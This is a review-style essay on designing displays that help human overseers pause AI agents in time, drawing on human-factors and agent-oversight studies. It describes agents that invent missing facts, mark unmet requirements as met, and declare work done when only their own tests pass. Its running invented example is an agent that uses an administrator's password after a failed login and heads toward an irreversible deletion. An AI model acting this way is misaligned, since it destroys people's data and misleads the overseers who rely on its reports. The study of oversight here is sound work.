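In the third study, an agent carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant. Separate displays showed which step it was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. These displays did not improve the crews' awareness or help them achieve their goals, and the crews became worse at detecting deviations in the plant and at verifying information.

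This matters for overseers of AI agents because the agent in the third study is much closer to a coding agent than a valve controller is. But when the third study replaced component automation with an agent, it also moved the information from beside the components to separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the new screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

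If the separate screens caused the problem, a designer could put the projection beside the thing it affects. For the deletion, the display would show "48,000 records about to be deleted" next to the name of the database, not in a separate window about the agent. Better placement would help less if the agent itself caused the problem. A fourth study that showed an agent's activity beside each component would help determine which was the cause.

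### The Minecraft experiments

Paleja and colleagues measured awareness and performance in separate experiments so that the freezes would not disturb performance. In both experiments, a person and an agent worked together on a house in the video game Minecraft. The agent gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase giving the agent's current status, and a decision tree. The tree is a small diagram showing which facts the agent checks and which action follows from each result, with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked multiple-choice questions.

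| Awareness compared with no explanation | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the situation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehending the agent | Better | Better |
| Projecting its next actions | No significant difference reported | Better |

The explanations didn't improve perception, probably because people could already see the agent's view of the game on their screens. Only the tree, which shows what the agent would do if circumstances changed, helped people predict its behaviour.

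In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house with the agent as fast as they could. They did this three times, once with each kind of explanation and once with none. The researchers had first timed everyone building alone, and the times fell into two clusters, so they called the 17 faster builders experts and the other 13 novices.

The novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree gave them no significant benefit, though it had produced the best awareness in the first experiment. The experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. A display of how the agent chose its actions slowed them less than one that also showed how it guessed what the player was doing. Participants nevertheless rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate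 than the agent without explanations.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already understood the agent well enough, because it was programmed to be helpful, so they spent attention reading the explanations without learning much. This result is weak evidence against the prediction that experts gain the most from cues. In the recognition-primed decision model, a cue is a sign that matters to a decision, such as smoke that stays dark, and a running commentary on a cooperative agent contains few of those. The experiment also measured building speed, and nobody had to stop the agent from doing harm, so it is better evidence that explanations take up attention than that they would slow an expert's response to a failure.

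### Whether better awareness leads to better intervention

If awareness were what improved performance, the two should rise and fall together. Five of the comparisons above measured both, although the Minecraft results come from different people:

| | Awareness | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear study | No change | Better |
| Second nuclear study | Better with reasons for failures | Better |
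| Third nuclear study | No change | No better, and worse at detecting deviations |
| Second convoy experiment | No improvement | Little change in complacent behaviour |
| Minecraft decision tree | Better | No benefit for novices; experts slower with explanations |

Situation awareness and performance didn't consistently improve together. In the first nuclear study, performance improved but awareness did not, while participants in the Minecraft study gained awareness without performing better. The nuclear crews rated their own awareness in the first two studies, so the ratings may have missed a real improvement. Still, the results give little evidence that a display that raises awareness scores will also improve interventions.

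Few researchers have directly tested the link between situation awareness and performance. Only five of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues measured awareness, workload and performance together. In six of the 17, people responded to an agent's proposals, the task most like approving or blocking an action, but only one of those six measured awareness. Mercado's participants rejected more bad plans when they saw more information, but it is unclear whether improved awareness was the reason.

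An overseer can be well informed and still intervene badly. She may spend so long reading that she acts too late, which could also be what slowed the Minecraft experts. She may score well on questions about how the agent chooses its actions but not notice that it is in the wrong database. Or she may understand the problem but choose the wrong remedy, as many people did when they tried to land the damaged drone where it couldn't land.

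A more useful test would be whether a display shows the overseer the fact her decision depends on, soon enough for her to use it. In the deletion example, that fact is whether customers' records are about to be lost. Researchers could freeze a simulation and ask participants only about that fact, then have other participants go through the same moment without interruption and count how many press pause.

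### Knowing the world and knowing the agent

To foresee harm, an overseer needs to know both what the agent will do next and what that action will affect. A database administrator knows that the live database holds customers' records and that the website depends on it, but she has no reason to act if she doesn't know that a deletion is coming. A newcomer might see the pending deletion but think the records are test data.

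A projection can combine facts about the agent and the world in one statement. "The agent will run a deletion command" is about the agent, and "The live database has no backup" is about the world. "The agent will permanently delete 48,000 customer records" gives the overseer the combined result, so she doesn't have to work it out in the few seconds she has.

Projections don't help when people can easily make them themselves. In one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, a robot told its operator that it was turning because of an obstacle, and in which direction. Adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision did not improve awareness, presumably because operators already knew why robots steer around obstacles. By contrast, people who oversaw drones became more aware of the situation when the display showed the drones' past, present or projected flight paths. Some evidence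 suggests that such displays also helped people start evasive manoeuvres sooner, but the displays gave other information too, so the projections may not be the cause.

A forecast can also make decisions worse. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which people chose routes for soldiers and a robot. When the display added a prediction of how each choice would affect supplies, people used more fuel than when it showed only the reasoning. The review doesn't establish why.

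### When an action cannot be undone

If the company can restore deleted records, the overseer can wait and see what the agent does. If it deletes the wrong ones, she can stop it and restore them, so a forecast would only have saved some trouble. If the company can't restore the records, any useful sign has to appear before the agent deletes them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless pause wastes 2 minutes. If restoring the records would take an hour, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30. If the records can't be restored and the company would lose 1,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to 1 in 30,000. An overseer can't judge how likely a mistake must be to justify a pause unless she knows whether the action is reversible, so a warning that it cannot be undone is one of the most useful things a projection can include.

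A projection can also lengthen the time budget, which cues and stories about the present can't do. If the agent writes a plan before it acts, and the planned deletion appears on the screen 30 seconds before the command does, the overseer has 50 seconds instead of 20. Even the seven-second story would then leave her plenty of time. But agents revise their plans, so the further ahead a display projects, the more often it will show actions that the agent would never have taken, and the more needless stops it will cause.

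### A projection display for the deletion

In the invented example, the overseer gets no early warning, and the command will run in 20 seconds. The display could read:

| | |
|---|---|
| Task | Delete about 300 test records |
| Next, in 20 seconds | Delete 48,000 customer records |
| Result | Permanent loss, customers locked out |

The 20 seconds should count down so the overseer can see whether she has time to check anything before pausing. The first line is there because a projection alone doesn't show whether the action is a mistake, since companies sometimes delete thousands of customer records on purpose, for instance when a law requires it.

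These 20 words take about 5 seconds to read. Suppose the expert and the newcomer then each need 4 seconds to understand the situation. If they also take 5 seconds to notice the display, 3 to choose and 2 to act, both finish after 19 seconds and save the records. The newcomer does as well as she did with the cue that added "real customers' records, cannot be restored", which was already partly a projection. The expert would have finished 2 seconds sooner with the shortest cue, because she could foresee the rest herself.

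The agent shouldn't write this forecast on its own. If it works from the false assumption that the administrator's password opens the test database, it will predict the deletion of some old test records, and the display will reassure the overseer when she should be worried. Separate software can avoid this by running only the command's search on the connected database, counting the matching records, and checking whether a backup exists. It can then report that the command would permanently delete 48,000 records, despite the agent's mistake.

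That check can reveal that customers will be locked out only if someone has recorded that the website's login page depends on those records. If nobody has, the designer can omit the lockout, since a permanent loss of customer records is reason enough to press pause.

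## How much to say under time pressure, and when to say it

The projection display for the deletion takes about 5 of the overseer's 20 seconds to read. A longer display would take more of that time, but a shorter one might leave her unable to tell a mistake from a routine clean-up. The designer can also give her information before the agent starts or after she has paused it, when reading doesn't use up any of the 20 seconds.

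### Halving the time limit

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested whether more information makes up for less time. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated system's advice about which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a version of the task. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. Some scores matter more than others on a given mission, and conditions such as rain on a vehicle's route can change its scores. With low transparency, the display shows only how much weight the system gives each score. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the system rates better on each score, and bar graphs showing how it worked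 this out. If the system has overlooked some rain, the rain symbol is missing from the graph, so a participant who compares the graph with the map can catch the mistake.

In the experiment with two time limits, people were less accurate and reported a higher workload when they had only 12 seconds. They were more accurate with high transparency than with low, but the extra information did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. In a hypothetical example, cutting the limit from 25 seconds to 12 might lower accuracy from 80% to 72% with low transparency and from 86% to 78% with high transparency. High transparency would then add 6 percentage points at either limit, but the shorter limit would still lower accuracy by 8 points.

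The improvement was also less useful for overseers than it sounds, because their main job is to stop bad actions. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, high transparency mainly led people to accept more good advice. It did less to help them reject bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the system in general. Mercado's and Wright's participants, however, rejected more bad plans when they saw the reasons.

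### Showing how confident the system is

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also tested whether people judge advice better when they know how confident the system is. In their study, 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each, and the system's advice was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the system was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and learned beforehand that these meant the advice was 90% or 60% likely to be right.

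Overall, the labels made no significant difference to accuracy, decision time or workload, but the students did use them. When the system was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its bad and its good advice, took longer, and found the mission harder work. Their ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity, d') didn't change significantly, so the labels mainly affected how readily they rejected advice (response bias).

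That was a reasonable way to use the labels, because people should intervene more readily when bad advice is more common, and advice was wrong about four times as often when the system was somewhat confident (40% against 10%). But knowing how often such advice is wrong doesn't help anyone find a particular mistake. The researchers had thought the lower label might prompt people to check the graphs for mistakes, but the graphs helped no more on those missions than on the others.

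Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also discuss a 2006 experiment in which a confidence display made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. But the low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite was usually correct. A common strategy was to disagree with it every time, which led pilots to make the wrong choice whenever the advice was right.

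In the invented deletion example, a confidence display could make the overseer less likely to stop the agent, because an agent that has mistaken the live database for the test one would probably report high confidence. A statement of what the agent hasn't checked, such as "Database not confirmed", would help her more because she would know to check which database it is using.

### Letting operators choose the detail

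Designers could let each operator ask for more detail instead of setting one level for everyone. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with the vehicle task. In one part, participants chose low or high transparency for each mission. The researchers hoped that people who asked for the information would read it more carefully.

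People chose high transparency on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. They didn't choose it more often when a wrong decision would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than having either level on every mission.

High transparency didn't improve accuracy in these two experiments even when people had no choice, though it did help them decide faster. When the researchers pooled all their studies using this task, high transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions and reduced workload. So the average effect seems real, but it can easily fail to show up in a single experiment.

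A "show details" button therefore looks like a poor safeguard, because the overseer has to sense that she needs the details before she will click it. The deletion looks like a routine clean-up, so she would probably consider it an easy case. The facts she needs to decide whether to pause should appear without a click, while the history of the failed login can stay behind a button.

The right amount may also depend on the person. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), more transparency improved accuracy only for people who were good at controlling their attention. Urging people to be careful may not help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants got a message whenever they trusted the system too much or too little, telling them to take their time and check the display. The message did not make them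 more accurate, but higher transparency did.

### Why extra detail often seems to cost nothing

Reviews mostly find that transparency adds little to workload or decision time. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no added workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, most studies show that transparency either shortens decision time or leaves it unchanged. However, ship navigators took longer to understand a system when it displayed its reasoning, and explanations slowed expert Minecraft players.

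Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. A participant in the vehicle task has to work out how rain affects fuel use whether or not the display shows it, so the graphs leave her less to work out. The navigators had to understand the system itself, so showing them more of its reasoning gave them more to understand. Extra information can save time when it replaces a calculation the person would otherwise do in her head.

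Time limits matter too. Extra reading does little harm if most people can read the whole display and decide within 25 seconds, but the same display might be too long for someone with 5. Participants in the vehicle experiments also got plenty of practice. In the confidence experiment, they completed a hundred missions at each level of transparency and got feedback after every one. An overseer may see a serious warning only a few times a year, and will read it more slowly.

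The way researchers measure time can also hide a drawback of long displays. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft measured decision times only for correct decisions, and counted a mission as incorrect if the participant ran out of time. If a long display had made some people run out of time, it would have lowered their accuracy without raising the average decision time. Accuracy rose in their experiment, so this probably didn't happen often, but comparing displays requires both measures.

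Faster decisions can also be less careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the system's advice with a calculator for a small penalty. With more transparency, they checked less often and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions, but they were no more accurate. An overseer who sees a detailed, orderly display might similarly feel that someone has already done the checking.

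Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effects of the extra information from those of the recommendation. More information made people faster and reduced their workload, but it improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation. People may need something definite to check for the information to be useful. For an overseer, that could be the agent's next command.

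Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The evidence that transparency takes no extra time is fairly good for practised people who have at least 20 seconds to judge a proposal, but much weaker for anyone with less time or less practice.

### Weighing understanding against workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical way to decide how much detail to keep. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The best explanation is the one that maximises

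I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail, Z is the simplified version the person sees, and Y is what she needs to know. I(X;Z) is the explanation's complexity, or how many bits of the original detail it keeps. I(Y;Z) is its informativeness, or how many bits it provides about Y. The trade-off parameter, β, sets the penalty for each bit of complexity. When β is close to zero, detail is barely penalized. As β rises, the best explanation merges details that lead to roughly the same conclusion.

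Suppose an agent is about to delete records from one of four databases, all equally likely. The chance that the overseer should stop it is 0% and 10% for the two test databases, and 90% and 100% for the two live ones. The display could show the database's name, only whether it is test or live, or nothing.

| Display | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score, β = 0.01 | Score, β = 0.2 | Score, β = 0.8 |
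|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2 | 0.77 | **0.75** | 0.37 | −0.83 |
| Test or live | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | **0.51** | −0.09 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The name is twice as complex as "test or live" but adds only about 0.05 bits of information about whether to stop the agent, so it is worth showing only when the penalty on detail, β, is very low. A designer might use a low β for an overseer who has already paused the agent and a higher one for an overseer with 20 seconds left.

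Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. In their first experiment, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward or a penalty. Participants saw a map that grouped the squares into up to eight coloured regions. They then ranked what mattered most for the reward, drew the best route they could across the grid, and rated their workload. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by something less relevant, such as their column, so two equally complex maps could differ in usefulness.

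The 45 participants included in the analysis understood the rewards better when the map allowed more accurate predictions of them. The correlations were strong for the rankings (0.83 and 0.97 in the two kinds of grid, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and fairly strong for the routes (0.68 and 0.63). Workload tended to rise with the map's complexity, with a correlation of 0.53 in one kind of grid and a non-significant 0.23 in the other. The correlation was significant with both kinds combined.

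A second experiment used colours instead of squares and found weaker relationships. Better maps no longer led to significantly better routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the map was separate from the grid where people planned their route, so they had to translate between the two. Separate screens may have caused similar trouble for the nuclear plant crews.

Participants had no time limit, so the study doesn't show how many bits a person can absorb in 20 seconds. The bit count also doesn't account for what the reader already knows. "Live database" has the same number of bits for an expert and a newcomer, but the newcomer needs much longer to see why it matters. The method is most useful for deciding which details to merge, and only after the designer has worked out what the overseer needs to know.

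### How long drivers need to take over

Much of the research on timing concerns cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle and then issue a takeover request. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these requests in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as a clear turn of the wheel or press of the brake. Takeover time therefore includes noticing, understanding, choosing and starting to act.

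In this research, the time budget is how long the driver has to respond after the request. An overseer's time budget can be longer because it starts at the first available sign of trouble.

The review cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which the average takeover time across studies was 2.72 seconds, with individual studies averaging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four car manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, give a shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some take much longer, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for many people.

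Dense traffic and demanding side tasks lengthen takeover time. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no side task took over in 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second. The evidence on age is mixed, with one study finding older drivers about 0.7 seconds slower and another finding no significant difference. Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time, and usually perform better as a result, so a short takeover time isn't always a good sign.

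Time budgets can also be too long. If a request comes very early, the driver may see no danger and ignore it as a false alarm. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, note that many experiments allow 7 seconds and that Mercedes-Benz allows 10. They propose predicting how long a driver will need in the circumstances, then adding a buffer for the manoeuvre.

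A simulator study tested this idea with 57 drivers and concluded that a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds was best for safety and comfort. But every driver had a 7-second budget, so a 6-second buffer meant that the driver had responded within one second. Quick drivers may be more alert or more skilled, so the experiment doesn't show that a slow driver would do as well with a longer buffer.

The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on drivers' own sense of how much time they need. Drivers given a more demanding memory task before the request came closer to a collision but didn't feel significantly shorter of time.

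### Reflexes and deliberate responses

According to the review by Liang and colleagues, the time drivers take to get physically ready changes little from one situation to another. Getting ready, such as by putting a hand on the wheel, is mostly a reflex. The differences are mainly in how long drivers take to make a deliberate input, such as steering around a crash, which requires thought.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers in a similar simulator set-up. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, and the link was strongest for reflexive responses. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver feels able to handle and what the situation demands.

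The results suggest that an explanation's effect depends on when it arrives. Awareness can speed up a driver's reflex only if the driver already has it when the takeover request comes. An explanation that arrives with the request is probably too late for that, and reading it uses up spare capacity when the driver needs it most. However, drivers rated their own awareness and capacity after each takeover, so they may have given higher ratings when the takeover went well.

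Pausing an agent takes one simple action, like putting a hand on the wheel, and the overseer can usually think afterwards. A driver steering around a crash at 100 km/h has to think and react at almost the same time.

### Before, during or after

Walch and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly to a takeover request when an explanation came with it. Wiehr and colleagues found that drivers preferred an early explanation. Körber and colleagues gave the explanation after the takeover, when it could no longer delay the driver's response. The first two results favour keeping explanations out of the seconds right after a request, though a preference is weaker evidence than a measured delay.

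In the drone takeover experiment, a spoken reason given with the request helped people, but they had ten seconds to listen before they could answer.

A designer can therefore divide the information by what the overseer needs it for:

| When she gets it | Purpose | In the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Knowing what would be dangerous | The live database holds customers' records and has no backup. |
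| With the warning | Deciding whether to pause | In 20 seconds the agent will permanently delete 48,000 customer records. |
| After the pause | Repairing the damage and preventing a repeat | The test login failed, so the agent used an administrator's password. |

Information given before the run could help the newcomer most. If she had already known what the live database held, she might have understood the bare cue in 5 seconds instead of 12. Her total would then have fallen from 24 seconds to 17, the same as the expert's.

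Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) provide some support for explaining in advance in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. In the instructions for a simplified ship-collision task, they told some participants which features of the situation the automated aid used to make its recommendations. These participants followed the aid more and performed better. But following the aid more helps only when its advice is good enough, so a briefing for overseers should also cover the agent's known weaknesses.

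Explaining in advance is difficult because nobody knows exactly what will go wrong. A briefing can list the dangerous databases, but not the password the agent will find an hour later. It also has to be short enough to remember.

A two-stage request is a compromise between explaining early and explaining late. In a car, the driver gets one warning to prepare and a second to act. An agent's display could likewise show "Deletion coming up: check the database" when the agent plans the step, and the full projection when the command is ready to run. But early warnings about harmless steps would soon tire the overseer, who might stop reading them.

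After the pause, the overseer can learn from the problem as well as repair it, because she can compare what she thought was happening with what actually happened. The causal explanation can therefore include any sign she could have spotted sooner.

### Short waits while an agent runs

Software agents often work for a few minutes without needing anything from their users. An overseer who watches during this time can build her awareness before anything goes wrong. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about what they do during these waits.

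Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One stopped a run after seeing the agent looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and people found the agent's record of its steps hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media. They couldn't tell how long a wait would last, so they found it hard to decide whether to stay.

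The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the main one. It follows what the agent is doing and lists decisions the agent has made without asking, along with ideas for what to do next. The user can question it freely, because nothing said in Sidecar changes the agent's work unless she passes it to the main chat.

Sixteen people worked with and without Sidecar while an agent built a web app or made a video. With it, they spent less time switching away during waits and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. They also noticed things they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. However, they reported a higher mental workload. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which they welcomed, but they also had to work out how the suggestions related to the main chat. Suggestions about steps too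 far ahead were especially hard to use.

Building a web app rarely calls for an emergency stop, so the study doesn't show whether Sidecar would help anyone prevent harm. It does suggest that a good time to show an agent's unstated decisions is while the user is waiting for it. In the deletion example, the line "Test login failed; using an administrator's password instead" might appear two minutes before the deletion command. The overseer could then pause the agent, read the full explanation and correct the login long before the 20 seconds began.

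The overseer would have to be looking at the screen, though. The people Pu and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of help to stay in the background, without pop-ups. A side panel like that suits someone who has chosen to keep watching, but an overseer who has picked up her phone won't notice it.

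## Action logs, evidence links and requirement lists for software agents

When an overseer looks back at the screen after checking her phone, she has to work out what the agent did in the meantime. Most software agents keep a trace of their steps for this purpose. Traces are long, so researchers have tried shortening them, linking them to evidence, and replacing them with a list of requirements the work must meet.

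### What an overseer sees now

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for an agent that works in a web browser, has most of the usual displays. One half of the screen shows the task, the agent's plan, a line of text for each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other half shows the live browser and screenshots from earlier in the run. The user can change the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any point, and the agent needs approval for steps that can't be undone. When it finishes, the agent gives its answer and briefly explains how it got there. The next section covers how often people catch bad actions when asked for approval.

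People who use coding agents typically see the edited code, the agent's replies and the results of automatic tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that checking this work is tedious and manual, and that tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise. It suggests that agents fit the evidence to the task, such as by showing a screenshot of a web page or explaining how a data-processing program handled missing values.

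Some products also display the model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven providers in March 2026 and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary of the reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text.

Most of a typical trace doesn't help anyone judge the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 web agent runs and marked the steps a person would need to see to check the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, and three counted as evidence. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

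### Watching a browsing agent at work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reports three 2026 studies of Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, step in or try again. Among runs that did not hit technical problems or run out of time, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

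In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

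One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, so closer reading alone can't solve the problem.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirement lists

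The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a run. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation design gave a short written justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The requirement list showed what had to be true of the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, but left out most of the process. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, one was that the family wouldn't bring guests.

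This time the agent had already finished. Participants judged whether its answer was correct, and they could open the original trace whenever they wanted.

| | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. The percentages imply that participants judged about 23 wrong answers and 12 right ones with each design. With the usual correction for perfect scores, d', a measure of how well people told the two apart, is about 0.9 for the flowchart, 0.9 for the citations and 2.1 for the list.

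These figures are rough. Each design had its own three tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted that as correct for some tasks. The times include the time participants spent thinking aloud and typing an explanation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat the study as exploratory, a way to choose a design to test properly.

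### Why a reasonable process reassured people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked sensible. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another accepted an answer because the agent had visited the right website and its staff directory.

Many of these agents' mistakes happened inside a sensible step. The recipe agent went to the right page but didn't scroll down to the relevant section. The aquarium agent looked for the youth price and then made one up. A flowchart box labelled "Find youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up. If right and wrong answers come from equally reasonable plans, a reasonable plan has a likelihood ratio close to 1 in signal detection terms, so seeing one should hardly change the overseer's mind about whether the answer is right.

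The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display offered support for every criterion they could think of. Others didn't open every screenshot when a claim had several, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't.

People still needed to see the agent's steps. Some found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped one, such as reading a hotel or trail review to see whether the reviewer had brought a child. Several felt lost with the requirement list and went back to the original trace eight times in total, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. That probably explains some of the extra time.

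### Why stated assumptions exposed errors

A trace records what the agent did, so an overseer has to notice for herself what the agent didn't do or never asked. An assumption list shows her some of those gaps. For the aquarium, it could have included "Youth price estimated, not found" and "Family lives outside Washington State". An overseer from Seattle would have seen that the second assumption was wrong without reading the trace.

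Half of the participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant ranked the list first because it showed what the agent could not find, and complained that the other two designs showed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

Seeing the agent's assumptions also lets overseers contribute knowledge that only they have. The agent can't know where the family lives unless somebody tells it, and people rarely think to mention it in advance. In the first study, participants often changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what was available. A requirement list written before the run would have missed those changes, whereas a list of assumptions gives the person something to disagree with.

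### A combined display

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked the two. Clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that something contradicted the requirement.

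Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

| | Standard display | Combined display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to judge, when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
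| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. With 12 people, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

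The counts implied by the published averages are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the standard display and the same number with the combined display, so the combined display was no better for an overseer whose main job is to stop bad actions. The whole improvement came from right answers, two of which people had rejected with the standard display.

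The combined display may have been worse in one respect, because people who accepted a wrong answer were about as confident (4.8) as people who accepted a right one (4.7). With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident (3.6 versus 5.0), and their doubt was a useful sign that they should look again.

The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. They made the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. One participant said the ticks made the system look 100% confident. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss a mistake elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

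### Who ticks the boxes

An agent that has made a mistake without noticing will mark the requirement it has broken as met. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, show how common this is among coding agents. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of real projects and ran ten agents on them. The agents typically declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. Models asked to judge whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

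People gain little by asking the agent to check itself. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants made extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but in 23 of those the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" the code. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half and 51% after seeing their results halfway through. They didn't check more often, but their checks seem to have become better aimed, and they more often recognised what the check results meant.

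For the invented deletion, suppose the company has set three requirements. The same list could look very different depending on who fills it in:

| | Filled in by the agent | Checked by separate software |
|---|---|---|
| Test database only | Met | Not met |
| Records over a year old | Met | Met |
| Backup first | Unknown | Not met |
| Assumption: administrator's password opens the test database | Missing | False |

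The agent's version leaves out the assumption that it is in the right database because the agent has treated that assumption as a fact. This is an honest mistake, but it is dangerous because the agent is in the wrong database, and an overseer who sees two ticks and a question mark might let the command run and ask about the backup later.

The three checked requirements total 15 words, which take just under 4 seconds to read. If the overseer then needs 5 seconds to understand the list, and the usual 10 to notice, choose and act, she finishes after about 19 seconds and saves the records. "Not met" is already a judgement, so a newcomer might manage this as well as an expert. Adding the assumption would take her about 2 more seconds, and she would be too late. The assumption would help her far more when the agent first uses the password, because no deletion is pending yet.

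Without the "test database only" line, the list would show one tick and one cross, and the overseer might conclude that the backup was the only problem.

### Links to the evidence

A third option is to give people less to read and let them check it at the source. Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages an agent relied on. It then reopens each page as the agent left it, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the important parts in red.

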